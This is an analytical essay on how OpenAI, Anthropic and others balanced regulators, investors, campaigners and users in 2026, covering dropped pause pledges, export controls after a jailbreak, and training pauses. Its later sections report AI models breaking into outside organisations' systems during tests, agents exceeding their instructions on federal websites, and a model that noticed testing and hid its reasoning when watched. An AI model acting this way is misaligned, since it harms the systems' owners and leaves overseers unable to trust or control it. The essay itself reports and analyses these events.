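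Adults accepted a system that might mistake them for children, but didn't get the extra freedom that was supposed to follow under the original compromise. OpenAI first satisfied the groups that had regulators, courts or money behind them, whereas adult users could only complain or cancel their subscriptions.

### Anthropic and the US government

Within a few months, the government pressed Anthropic for both stricter and looser safety measures. Early in 2026 the Department of Defense wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. The company refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The department then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

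By the summer, officials were worried about too few safeguards. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reported that Amazon had flagged a jailbreak, a way of tricking a model into bypassing its safety rules, and that this eventually led the government to impose export controls on Anthropic. Industry and government had no agreed scale for judging when a jailbreak was serious enough to justify action. One person familiar with the dispute told Axios that such a scale might have prevented the controls.

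The officials' demands differed in legal force. Export controls are binding, but vetting a model before release was harder to classify because the administration described the provisions of its June executive order on cybersecurity as voluntary. OpenAI announced the wide release of GPT-5.6 only after negotiating with the government, though the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision. Developers still had good reason to cooperate, because they had just seen what happened to Anthropic's Fable model. Altman called the negotiations "a very productive process" and told CNBC that companies needed to be confident in their safety claims.

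AI models faced more checks before release, as safety campaigners had long wanted, even though President Trump had promised less regulation. His administration had scrapped a Biden-era rule that made companies share their safety test results, including results on jailbreaks. Anthropic and OpenAI both eventually got the go-ahead from officials before releasing their latest models widely. But agencies sometimes disagreed, so even a company that wanted to comply could struggle to find out what it had to do.

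Giving up military business would hurt Anthropic, but the company could still sell Claude to everybody else. An obstacle to releasing its main product threatened far more of its revenue. This difference in dependence on the government explains the contrast between the two disputes fairly well, whereas power and urgency alone would have suggested that Anthropic would give the Defense Department what it wanted. Anthropic's leaders also cared about the military limits, though, and a company with the same finances and different leaders might have dropped them.

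Amazon's warning led to restrictions on Anthropic, even though Amazon is one of the company's largest investors and supplies much of its computing power. Amazon also sells Claude to its own cloud customers, so it had reasons besides the value of its stake to worry about a weakness.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's best-known safety promise was voluntary. Its Responsible Scaling Policy contained "if-then" commitments, under which the company would put a specified safeguard in place or pause if a model reached a certain dangerous capability. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause development when the company couldn't meet its safety thresholds.

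Gallagher's critical account of the change, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, relays two reasons from inside Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that it couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". The other reason given was that if Anthropic paused alone, other companies would build the same systems anyway, perhaps with less care.

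Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, was more concerned with how the rule affected judgement inside the company. He said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a very costly slowdown, so the people measuring the risk had a reason to find that it hadn't. Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

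Karnofsky's argument is stronger than it may look, because a strict rule can make a company less honest about the facts that trigger it. A company may produce better information under a policy that requires a frank report but leaves the decision open. But the same argument would justify abandoning almost any burdensome safety threshold. An alternative is to keep the threshold and have somebody outside the company measure whether the model has crossed it. This removes the temptation that worried Karnofsky, though it doesn't address Kaplan's concern about competitors.

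Gallagher also objects to how Anthropic handled California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Anthropic had endorsed the bill. Shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards for them. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, which Anthropic could change without breaking the law, and the company changed them within months.

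A lawyer would probably have advised the same split, since a company that puts its most ambitious promises into a legal filing can be punished for missing them, while a rival that promised little is safe. The law therefore rewards modest frameworks. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which was less than half an hour's revenue for Anthropic when its revenue was running at nearly $20 billion a year. The two theories make different predictions here, because California's claim was legitimate and backed by law, but Anthropic had little to lose by doing the minimum.

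Other developers kept their published policies and stretched them. Gallagher, who draws on the records of the Midas Project, a group that tracks such changes, gives these cases:

- xAI set a rule in August 2025 against deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and argued that the rule didn't apply to a coding model.
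- OpenAI's own framework appeared to require safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) for GPT-5.3-Codex, because the company rated the model's cyber capability as high. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods.
- Google released an updated Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. It first pointed to its evaluations of the older model, and later said that it had run additional ones.

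In each case, the company wanted to go ahead with a launch and was the only one judging whether it had followed its own rule. But a project that looks for broken promises will miss most of the launches that a framework delayed or changed, because companies seldom announce those delays and changes. These cases therefore show that a company can put a release ahead of its commitments, but not how often this happens.

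### How developers avoid choosing

OpenAI and Anthropic rarely told any side that it had lost outright. OpenAI's main method was to split users into groups with different rules, which works best when the company can tell the groups apart. Splitting users can't resolve conflicting demands about the same person, such as when a parent wants alerts about a teenager's account and the teenager wants privacy.

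A company can also sequence the demands, granting one now and promising the other for later. This can be responsible, as when age checks come before erotic content. But it also favours the group whose demand comes first, since the company can take credit for both steps and then cancel the second. A group that agrees to wait can ask for a date, but the company can postpone it, as OpenAI did twice with its adult mode before shelving it.

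Companies also respond to a demand by asking for a law that covers everybody. On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and misled adults. They sought penalties, damages and changes to how it treats young users. They also wanted to restrict OpenAI's development of AI that can improve itself unless the company could ensure it was aligned with human values, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). In Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026), a spokesperson said OpenAI wanted to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry".

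This request makes economic sense because a safeguard that drives some users away hurts a company less if its competitors have to adopt it too. Kaplan's case against pausing alone rests on the same reasoning. But a general law takes years and may never pass, and in the meantime companies can use the request as a reason to do nothing. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) observes that the eight attorneys general chose not to wait for federal AI rules.

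A company's conduct before a law takes effect is a good sign of whether it means its appeal for common rules. In August 2026, Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. It then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures, which was in its own interest because it was already bearing the cost. OpenAI had introduced age prediction and a version for teenagers before the eight states sued, so whatever the quality of those protections, its appeal wasn't an excuse for inaction either. Anthropic's record is more mixed, because it supported SB 53 and then complied with a document that, by Gallagher's account, required little of it.

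### Do investors always win?

According to Gallagher, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard voluntary scaling policies once the policies became inconvenient. Training the most advanced models costs billions of dollars, and the investors and computing providers who pay for it won't tolerate commitments that reduce their returns. Even a company founded to pursue safety therefore has to behave like any other profit-seeking business to stay at the frontier.

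Anthropic's dropped pledge fits this prediction well, but it doesn't confirm the mechanism. Kaplan blamed competitors, and neither he nor Karnofsky is quoted as saying that an investor asked for the change. Competition and funding are hard to separate, since a company that falls behind will find it harder to raise money. Investors may therefore never have to demand such a change. The best evidence of their direct power is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Microsoft, the company's largest backer, offered to hire him and any staff who followed, and within days he was chief executive again. Most of the staff had threatened to leave, so Microsoft's money was only part of the pressure.

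The adult mode is a problem for the simplest form of the claim that profit rules. If the press accounts are right, investors got their way, but they wanted more restraint, perhaps because they expected lawsuits and damage to the brand to cost more than erotic subscriptions would earn. That would still be a profit motive. But if both dropping a safeguard and keeping one count as proof that profit rules, the claim can't be used to predict what a developer will do.

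A narrower, testable version is that funding pressure leads a company to drop a voluntary commitment when keeping it would delay the company's main models, but not when keeping it would sacrifice only a secondary product. The dropped pledge and the shelved adult mode both fit. Anthropic's limits on military use fit less well, because the company kept them at the risk of losing a major customer, although they didn't delay a release. The narrower version also doesn't cover binding demands. Export controls and the conversion of OpenAI's for-profit arm both affected investors directly, and in both cases the company had to deal with the government first.

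OpenAI's investors apparently helped to stop a product without any public vote. Shareholder proposals, the formal channel for investors, look weak beside this kind of private influence. Shareholders at Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft have used them to ask for reports on the risks of AI, but a company may ignore a proposal even if it wins. The same percentage of votes can also mean different things at different companies. Mark Zuckerberg's special shares give him a majority of the votes at Meta, so no proposal can pass there without him. If a founder holds 60% of the votes and opposes a proposal, a result of 20% in favour means that half of the other votes supported it. Amazon and Microsoft have no shareholder with that much control, so 20% would be a much poorer result there.

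## What happened when demands converged in the second half of 2026?

Between July and December 2026, campaigners, law officers and employees pressed OpenAI and Anthropic for stronger safety measures, while customers and investors worried about what a slowdown would cost them. Both companies delayed training their most capable models, and such a delay is one of the most expensive steps an AI developer can take. This suggests that more demands don't always lead to weaker responses. However, the evidence is limited, because most of the demands concerned the same problem and OpenAI's first pause came before the most prominent letters.

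### The incidents and the demands that followed

In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems during tests. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI startup, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 30 July Anthropic said that its staff had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found three affected organisations, which it didn't name. Meta reported one case on 5 August, and Google reported three on 18 September. The break-ins had caused no significant harm by the end of November, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, but the models had done things their developers hadn't planned or had prohibited.

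On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the leaders of the US Senate. They wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They wanted the government to set binding safety standards, independent auditors to examine advanced models whether or not the developer agreed, and states to keep the right to pass stricter laws.

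Eight days later, the attorneys general of 23 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa wrote to congressional leaders, according to ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI, warn of risks* (2026), though the article's list of signatories names 24 states. They asked for federal oversight of safety testing, international cooperation on the pace of AI, and leaders who could make safer decisions "unburdened by profit maximization". By the end of September, the White House had also reached its voluntary accord with OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. In the same half-year, OpenAI faced a letter from employees, inquiries by the Senate and the Federal Trade Commission, a hearing in Australia and requests for information from the European Union.

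The campaigners and the attorneys general wrote to Congress rather than to the developers, so OpenAI and Anthropic could leave the letters unanswered without appearing to refuse. Such letters take up less of a safety team's time than ones that call for a reply, but they could still lead to a new law.

President Trump agreed with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers, but then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

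### Customers, shareholders and revenue

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking the industry to slow down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out the three steps he proposed. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits, and governments would then try to coordinate worldwide. Altman publicly agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier.

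Investors and customers reacted less favorably. AI-related shares fell around the world the following Monday (Randall, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*). Some startups that buy from Anthropic and OpenAI were also alarmed (Hornstein, *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*). A startup expecting a better model next year may have promised its own customers features that depend on that model.

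The equity analyst Gil Luria doubted that investors would necessarily object, noting that the companies weren't offering to stop training models, buying computing power or selling shares. Anthropic had agreed to $517 billion of computing commitments in the 11 months to August, so it would need enormous revenue whatever pace it chose. But Altman called a stock market listing "ill-advised" for now and postponed OpenAI's until at least 2027.

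Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that its market value reached $2 trillion on the first day but had fallen to about $1.3 trillion by the end of the month. The listing makes Anthropic more like the companies in the shareholder studies, because its investors can now sell their shares within minutes of a safety announcement and can eventually file shareholder proposals.

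OpenAI's annualized revenue (what it would earn in a year at its current rate) was $50 billion at the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times (2026). That was nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter, which implies a target of a little over $60 billion. OpenAI had also cut back its latest funding round and committed to around $750 billion in computing by the end of the decade.

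Published figures for OpenAI's revenue conflict. In late September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, later said on the record that it was close to $50 billion at the end of that month, so the lower figure has better support. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, since OpenAI's measure adds a projection from recent usage to its subscription revenue.

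People familiar with OpenAI's finances blamed the slow quarter largely on the weak debut of a new model, GPT-6.2. The safety pauses may have contributed by leaving engineers less time to improve the model, but this is a guess.

### What the companies did and what it cost

OpenAI made its first slowdown public on 18 August. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that its unreleased model Astra might meet the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer.

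The new security standards caused "significant costs and delays" to research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), and monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during the work. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) also described resources shifting towards safety. The headline of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* suggests that Meta was speeding up at the same time.

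OpenAI nevertheless released Astra in September. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that outside testers had told the company they couldn't tell whether the model was safe. Astra recognised about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour was weak evidence that it was safe. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading. The August pause gave OpenAI time to improve its security but didn't resolve the testers' doubts before the launch.

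By 11 September, Altman had spoken at a staff meeting about a joint voluntary pause with rival developers, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). In the same week, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because heavy use of Astra had left it short of computing power. A company with too little computing power has to choose between serving customers and running more safety checks, even if it has plenty of money.

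On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had acted beyond their instructions while searching federal websites over the summer. Hours later it paused training of its latest models for the second time, Condon reported, and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the company's upgrades after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. The August measures were costly, but as a substantive response they succeeded only partly at best.

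On 28 September OpenAI also halted the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. The company said it had to balance what the model could do against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. This is a stronger case than the training pauses because OpenAI withheld a finished product from customers while it was trying to catch up with Anthropic.

Anthropic's largest step came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. He wrote that the delay would last at least six weeks and that Anthropic would extend it if its safety work fell short. According to Amodei, American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would take away almost half of a three-month lead.

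The delay is smaller than it sounds because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei conceded would make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reported that he presented the delay and the other voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, although it had continued to update its top models in the preceding months. Another rule bars staff from using a newly trained model for capabilities research during its first 14 days.

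A few hours after Amodei's statement, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and letting developers relax these limits as safety methods improve. They also wanted companies to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI" but gave no figure.

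The two statements differ most over who would enforce the limits. Amodei wanted Congress to require government or licensed testers, who could block a dangerous model. Altman and Brockman relied on standards that developers would share. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* noted that they did not say who would check compliance or what would happen after a breach. Their statement is therefore mostly symbolic for now. The exception is OpenAI's agreement to publish figures on its models' progress, which competitors could use.

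Such commitments can shrink, as the earlier promise to admit outside evaluators did. Anthropic made that promise in September and OpenAI followed. The blogger thezvi judged in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that, by the time of Amodei's second essay, both companies were letting evaluators in but not giving them an employee's full access. He attributes the gap to the expense of protecting trade secrets, and still counts the partial access as progress.

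### How varied were the demands on OpenAI?

The shareholder study's concentration index can also describe the demands on OpenAI, starting with five from the second half of 2026 whose content and source are clear.

| Demand | Issue | Type of demander |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition letter, 16 September | Control of advanced models | Campaign groups |
| Letter from 23 states, 24 September | Control of advanced models | State attorneys general |
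| White House accord, September | Control of advanced models | Federal executive |
| Lawsuit by eight states, 14 October | Harm to children and consumers | State attorneys general |
| Letter from 21 prosecutors, 3 December | Guns and violence | Mostly local prosecutors |

Three of the five demands concern the same issue and the other two each concern a different one, so heterogeneity by issue is 1 − (3² + 1² + 1²)/5² = 0.56. State attorneys general made two of the demands and three other types of demander made one each, so heterogeneity by type of demander is 1 − (2² + 1² + 1² + 1²)/5² = 0.72. Both scores are well above the 0.30 average for companies in the shareholder study, but several other ways of counting are just as reasonable.

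| Way of counting | By issue | By demander |
|---|---|---|
| Five demands, as above | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Treat the accord's audits as a separate issue | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Merge children with guns, and state with local law officers | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Merge all public offices into "government" | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Leave out the two letters to Congress | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Count the lawsuit's request on self-improving AI separately | 0.50 | 0.67 |
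| Add the other five demands, all on control of models | 0.34 | 0.88 |

The last row adds the employees' letter, the Senate and Federal Trade Commission inquiries, the Australian hearing and the EU requests. It is based on the assumptions that all five concerned the control of advanced models and that each came from a new type of demander. Adding them makes the demands more concentrated by issue but more spread out across types of demander, so a researcher who measured only one would miss the change in the other.

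The scores by issue in the table range from 0.34 to 0.72. In the shareholder study, that difference of 0.38 is more than one standard deviation and would correspond to a fall of about nine percentage points in the chance of a substantive response. With only five or ten demands, the choice of categories can produce most of that effect.

### Why was the response costly?

One simple explanation is that the demands concentrated on one issue. By 25 September, when OpenAI announced its second pause, the campaigners and the state attorneys general had both written about the control of advanced models. Heterogeneity by issue is therefore zero if only those two letters are counted. Better isolation and monitoring of models would also help OpenAI satisfy an auditor under the White House accord. When demands overlap this much, the theories of limited staff and attention don't predict much dilution.

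If that explanation is right, developers should have done less about demands on other issues. There is some weak evidence that they did. OpenAI launched its version of ChatGPT for teenagers on 18 August, the same day it announced the training pause, and Common Sense Media later found failures in its age checks and alerts. OpenAI hasn't said which engineering projects it paused that summer. If they included work on age checks or parental alerts, this would be a clear case of dilution. But age prediction is difficult in any case, and Common Sense Media ran about half of its tests before the launch.

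Incident reporting is another candidate. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI didn't report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and hasn't said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI attributes this at least partly to uncertainty about what the law covers. Both incidents also happened before the demands converged, so a staff shortage in the autumn can't explain why OpenAI didn't report the first one promptly.

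The severity of the incidents explains OpenAI's timing better than the letters do. Its first measures followed the Hugging Face attack and came weeks before the campaigners, the 23 states and the White House acted. The second pause came a few hours after new disclosures and a day after the states' letter. Serious incidents also prompt both the demands and the response, so the two would rise together even if the demands had no effect on OpenAI.

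Severity explains Anthropic's delay less well. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted it, and four months had passed since the company's July disclosure. But in his September essay he had named the Hugging Face attack as one of two developments that had hardened his view, so a competitor's incident may have influenced him. The other was AI's growing role in building its successors. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, added evidence for that concern by estimating that Anthropic was improving its models at certain tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

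This suggests that the developers were themselves alarmed. Altman said in August that progress had become "extremely rapid" and that OpenAI would "act unilaterally" until the industry agreed on standards, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. On 30 November he wrote that limits on superintelligence were "not a natural position for me to be excited about", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Lost training time and a shelved product are stronger evidence that the company was worried, because a chief executive gives up little by making such statements.

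Employees were also alarmed and may have pushed managers to act. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned in September and accused them of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, said publicly that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was more than 10%. OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers expressed concerns. Staff who favored caution there seem to have had enough influence to stop a release, unlike the employees who allegedly warned xAI about Grok.

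The release of the original Astra is hard to explain by alarm alone, as is a clause OpenAI added to its safety framework in 2025 that lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Rodriguez argues that competition makes every developer reluctant to slow down first, even when all of them would prefer a slower race. OpenAI and Anthropic did slow down first in 2026, but only for weeks, and neither gave up its position as a leading developer.

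The episode is therefore evidence against the simplest form of dilution, in which each extra demand weakens the response to all the others. It is much weaker evidence about varied demands, because most of the demands in this case concerned one problem. Google and Meta had incidents of the same kind, and comparing what all four companies delayed would help to separate the effects of incidents, demands and the leaders' own beliefs. The comparison would require internal release plans, because a company can call any change to a release date a safety delay.

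The campaigners and the states also did not get the binding federal rules they asked for. Only Congress could pass those, so even a large sacrifice by a company would have left their main demand unmet. Neither group had requested a two-week pause or a six-week delay, and the developers chose the form, length and end date of each measure themselves.

### Did the developers want regulation for their own benefit?

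Some critics think the calls for caution were a commercial strategy. UA.News reported that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to pursue "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. A market leader might, for example, help to write rules that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Rules on testing and auditing could have this effect, because a company that already employs hundreds of safety specialists can comply more cheaply than a newcomer.

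The economist Alex Tabarrok replied that real capture happens slowly, over years and mostly in private, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and are wary of the industry. Events in October partly undermine this defence. Outsiders couldn't examine a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress until someone leaked it. But one of the company's top lobbyists then promised to revise the bill, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. That promise suggests that public attention limits what a company can get, as Tabarrok's argument implies.

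Anthropic's published proposals contain several things that a company seeking protection would be expected to leave out. In June 2026, before the incidents, Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted mandatory testing for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported that the accompanying framework would make developers hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, and would assign evaluators so that companies couldn't pick the most lenient. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also states that any federal override of state laws should be "surgical".

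In November Amodei added that compliance with a federal law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. He would also apply the rules only to developers of the most advanced models and exempt smaller companies. The exemption addresses the usual criticism that regulation crushes newcomers, but a narrower one remains because a company such as Mistral or xAI would bear the full cost of compliance just as it caught up with the leaders.

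The June proposals show that Anthropic was already asking for regulation before the incidents and the autumn's letters, so neither can explain why it wanted rules. They may explain why it later accepted a costly delay to its next model, since lobbying alone doesn't require one. A sceptic could reply that six weeks was a small sacrifice for credibility with Congress.

Another suspicion is that Amodei's September essay was marketing before the share sale, one of several readings listed in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The essay's timing fits that suspicion, but the delay's timing doesn't, because Amodei announced it 11 days after the listing, when Anthropic already had its $81 billion. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so the delay didn't frighten investors, but a single day's movement can't show that they liked it, especially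 when the share is so volatile.

Alberto also quotes a similar accusation from China's *Global Times*, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to keep American control of the technology and shut others out of its governance. Amodei does want tighter limits on the sale of advanced chips to China, which would help his company's business as well as serve the security aims he cites.

OpenAI has attracted similar suspicion. When it published a plan for governing advanced AI in June, most commentators asked why it had written one, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The institute assessed whether the plan could work, and found that it listed obligations without explaining which had to come first. The plan did include a stronger federal body for testing models, which makes it more noticeable that the November statement gave government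 no specific role.

Altman and Brockman say openly that they want shared standards so that careful companies don't lose ground to careless ones. This would benefit OpenAI, but it would also remove a real obstacle to safer conduct, so self-interest doesn't make the proposal bad. Their choice of measure deserves more suspicion. They suggest setting thresholds partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that the scores are hard to compare between companies, and outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code. Unless an independent body measured the scores, each developer would report for itself whether it had reached the threshold.

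## Does uncertainty make AI developers more or less responsive?

In September 2026, campaigners and state attorneys general wrote to Congress asking for laws that might never pass, so AI developers had to decide how far to prepare for them. Some theorists expect companies in that position to conform and copy one another, while others expect them to wait. Developers have done some of each, and their choice seems to depend more on what they were unsure about than on how unsure they were.

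### Three kinds of uncertainty

In 1987 the management scholar Frances Milliken distinguished three kinds of uncertainty, which Sund (2015) summarises. State uncertainty means managers can't say how likely an event is. Effect uncertainty means they can't tell what the event would do to their own organisation. Response uncertainty means they don't know what their options are or how well those options would work.

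Whether Congress will override state AI laws is a case of state uncertainty. A new European ban illustrates the other two kinds. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to the law firm William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), the ban also applies to a general image tool if such images are a foreseeable, reproducible result and the tool lacks adequate safeguards. A developer may not know whether a regulator would consider those images a foreseeable result of its tool (effect uncertainty) or how much filtering is adequate (response uncertainty). The European Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, five weeks after the ban began, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated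 nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

American developers faced response uncertainty in the summer of 2026, when federal agencies vetted models without an agreed scale for rating how severe a jailbreak is. The agencies' budgets may be part of the problem, because a developer can't easily learn what will satisfy an agency that lacks the staff to work it out. Axios cites an estimate that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests models, needs $84 million a year to do its work under the president's AI plan. The center has $15 million.

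*Unpacking the uncertainty construct* examined more than 2,800 decisions by entrepreneurs about whether to launch a new product. More uncertainty made them less willing to launch, but their decisions also depended on which of Milliken's three types of uncertainty they faced. Because the study is about launches, it can't be used to predict whether an uncertain AI developer will hold back a safeguard or the model that needs one.

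### Why theorists disagree

In *Strategic Behavior in Institutional Environments*, Oliver expected uncertainty to make organisations more compliant, because managers who can't predict the future give up the illusion of controlling it and copy others in the hope of stability. DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, argued that organisations grow alike through coercion by governments and others with power over them, imitation, and the shared norms of a profession. They expected organisations to imitate one another more when goals are unclear and the technology is poorly understood, which describes AI safety fairly well. A developer that doesn't know how to control a very capable model can at least adopt the same kind of safety framework as its competitors.

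The blogger who summarises Oliver objects that uncertainty can also encourage new behaviour, and suggests that companies may imitate one another at first but experiment more if the uncertainty lasts. George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2006), in *Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change*, reconcile the two views in another way, arguing that managers who fear losing money or other resources take risks and try unconventional things, whereas managers who fear losing control do what everyone else does. Their examples include a university that adopted new budgeting practices when its funding was at risk, and activist organisations that took on conventional structures to keep control of their affairs. Managers who can't tell which kind of threat they face do both, taking some substantive and some symbolic actions that have little to do with each other.

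Economists have a different reason to expect inaction. In their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck treat the chance to invest as an option, which a company gives up when it spends the money. If the company can't recover the cost and will learn more later about whether the investment is worthwhile, it should often wait even when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. In simulations for *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986), McDonald and Siegel found that for reasonable parameter values it is best to wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

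The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied existing but vague laws. *Organizations and Law*, the Talking About Organizations podcast's notes on her 1992 article, explains that the US Civil Rights Act outlawed discrimination without clearly defining it. Employers therefore had to decide for themselves what counted as discrimination and how to measure compliance. Grantome, a grant database, reports in a summary of her later research that organisations responded to such laws by creating internal legal structures as symbols of attention to the law. Researchers knew little about whether these structures changed how organisations worked or encouraged employees to claim their rights. An AI developer's new safety committee raises the same doubt, because it shows that the company has noticed a law but not that the company makes safer decisions.

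### What waiting is worth

Suppose a developer is considering a safety measure that costs 10 and that it can't sell or undo (all figures here are invented). The measure is worth 24 to the company if a new rule requires it, and nothing otherwise. The developer thinks the chance of a rule is one half, expects to know within a year, and discounts next year's money at 10%.

Acting now: ½ × 24 − 10 = 2

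Waiting a year: ½ × (24 − 10)/1.1 = 6.4

Waiting is worth more than acting now because the developer never pays for a measure it turns out not to need. A developer that is unprepared for a new rule may also face an extra cost, such as a fine or a blocked launch. Acting now is worth more only if that extra cost is above 9.6, almost as much as the measure itself costs.

| Chance of the rule | Acting now | Waiting a year | Acting now wins if being unprepared costs more than |
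|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −4.0 | 3.2 | 31.6 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 |
| 75% | 8.0 | 9.5 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 11.6 | 11.5 | 0 |

A lawmaker who wants companies to prepare early can therefore raise the penalty or make the rule more certain. If the chance of the rule taking effect rises from 50% to 75%, the penalty needed falls by three-quarters. A modest fine that companies are sure of may work better than a large one they expect Congress or a court to remove.

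The example counts the 24 from the day the company acts. If the measure earns nothing until the rule arrives a year later, acting now is worth only 0.9 and the extra cost has to exceed 12. But the case for waiting weakens if the company can get its money back. If it could recover the full 10 after a year without a rule, acting now would be worth 6.5, slightly more than waiting. Trained reviewers can move to other work, so a developer recovers part of what it spent on them, but software built for one regulator's reporting form may have no other use.

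A developer with too few safety staff has another reason to wait, because it can assign them to a demand that already has a deadline. The calculation also leaves out any harm to the public during the year of waiting, unless that harm leads someone to sue the company, fine it or stop buying from it.

The same reasoning can favour safety when releasing a model is the step a company can't undo. For example, OpenAI paused training in August 2026 partly because it was unsure about Astra's hacking ability, but it still released the model in September.

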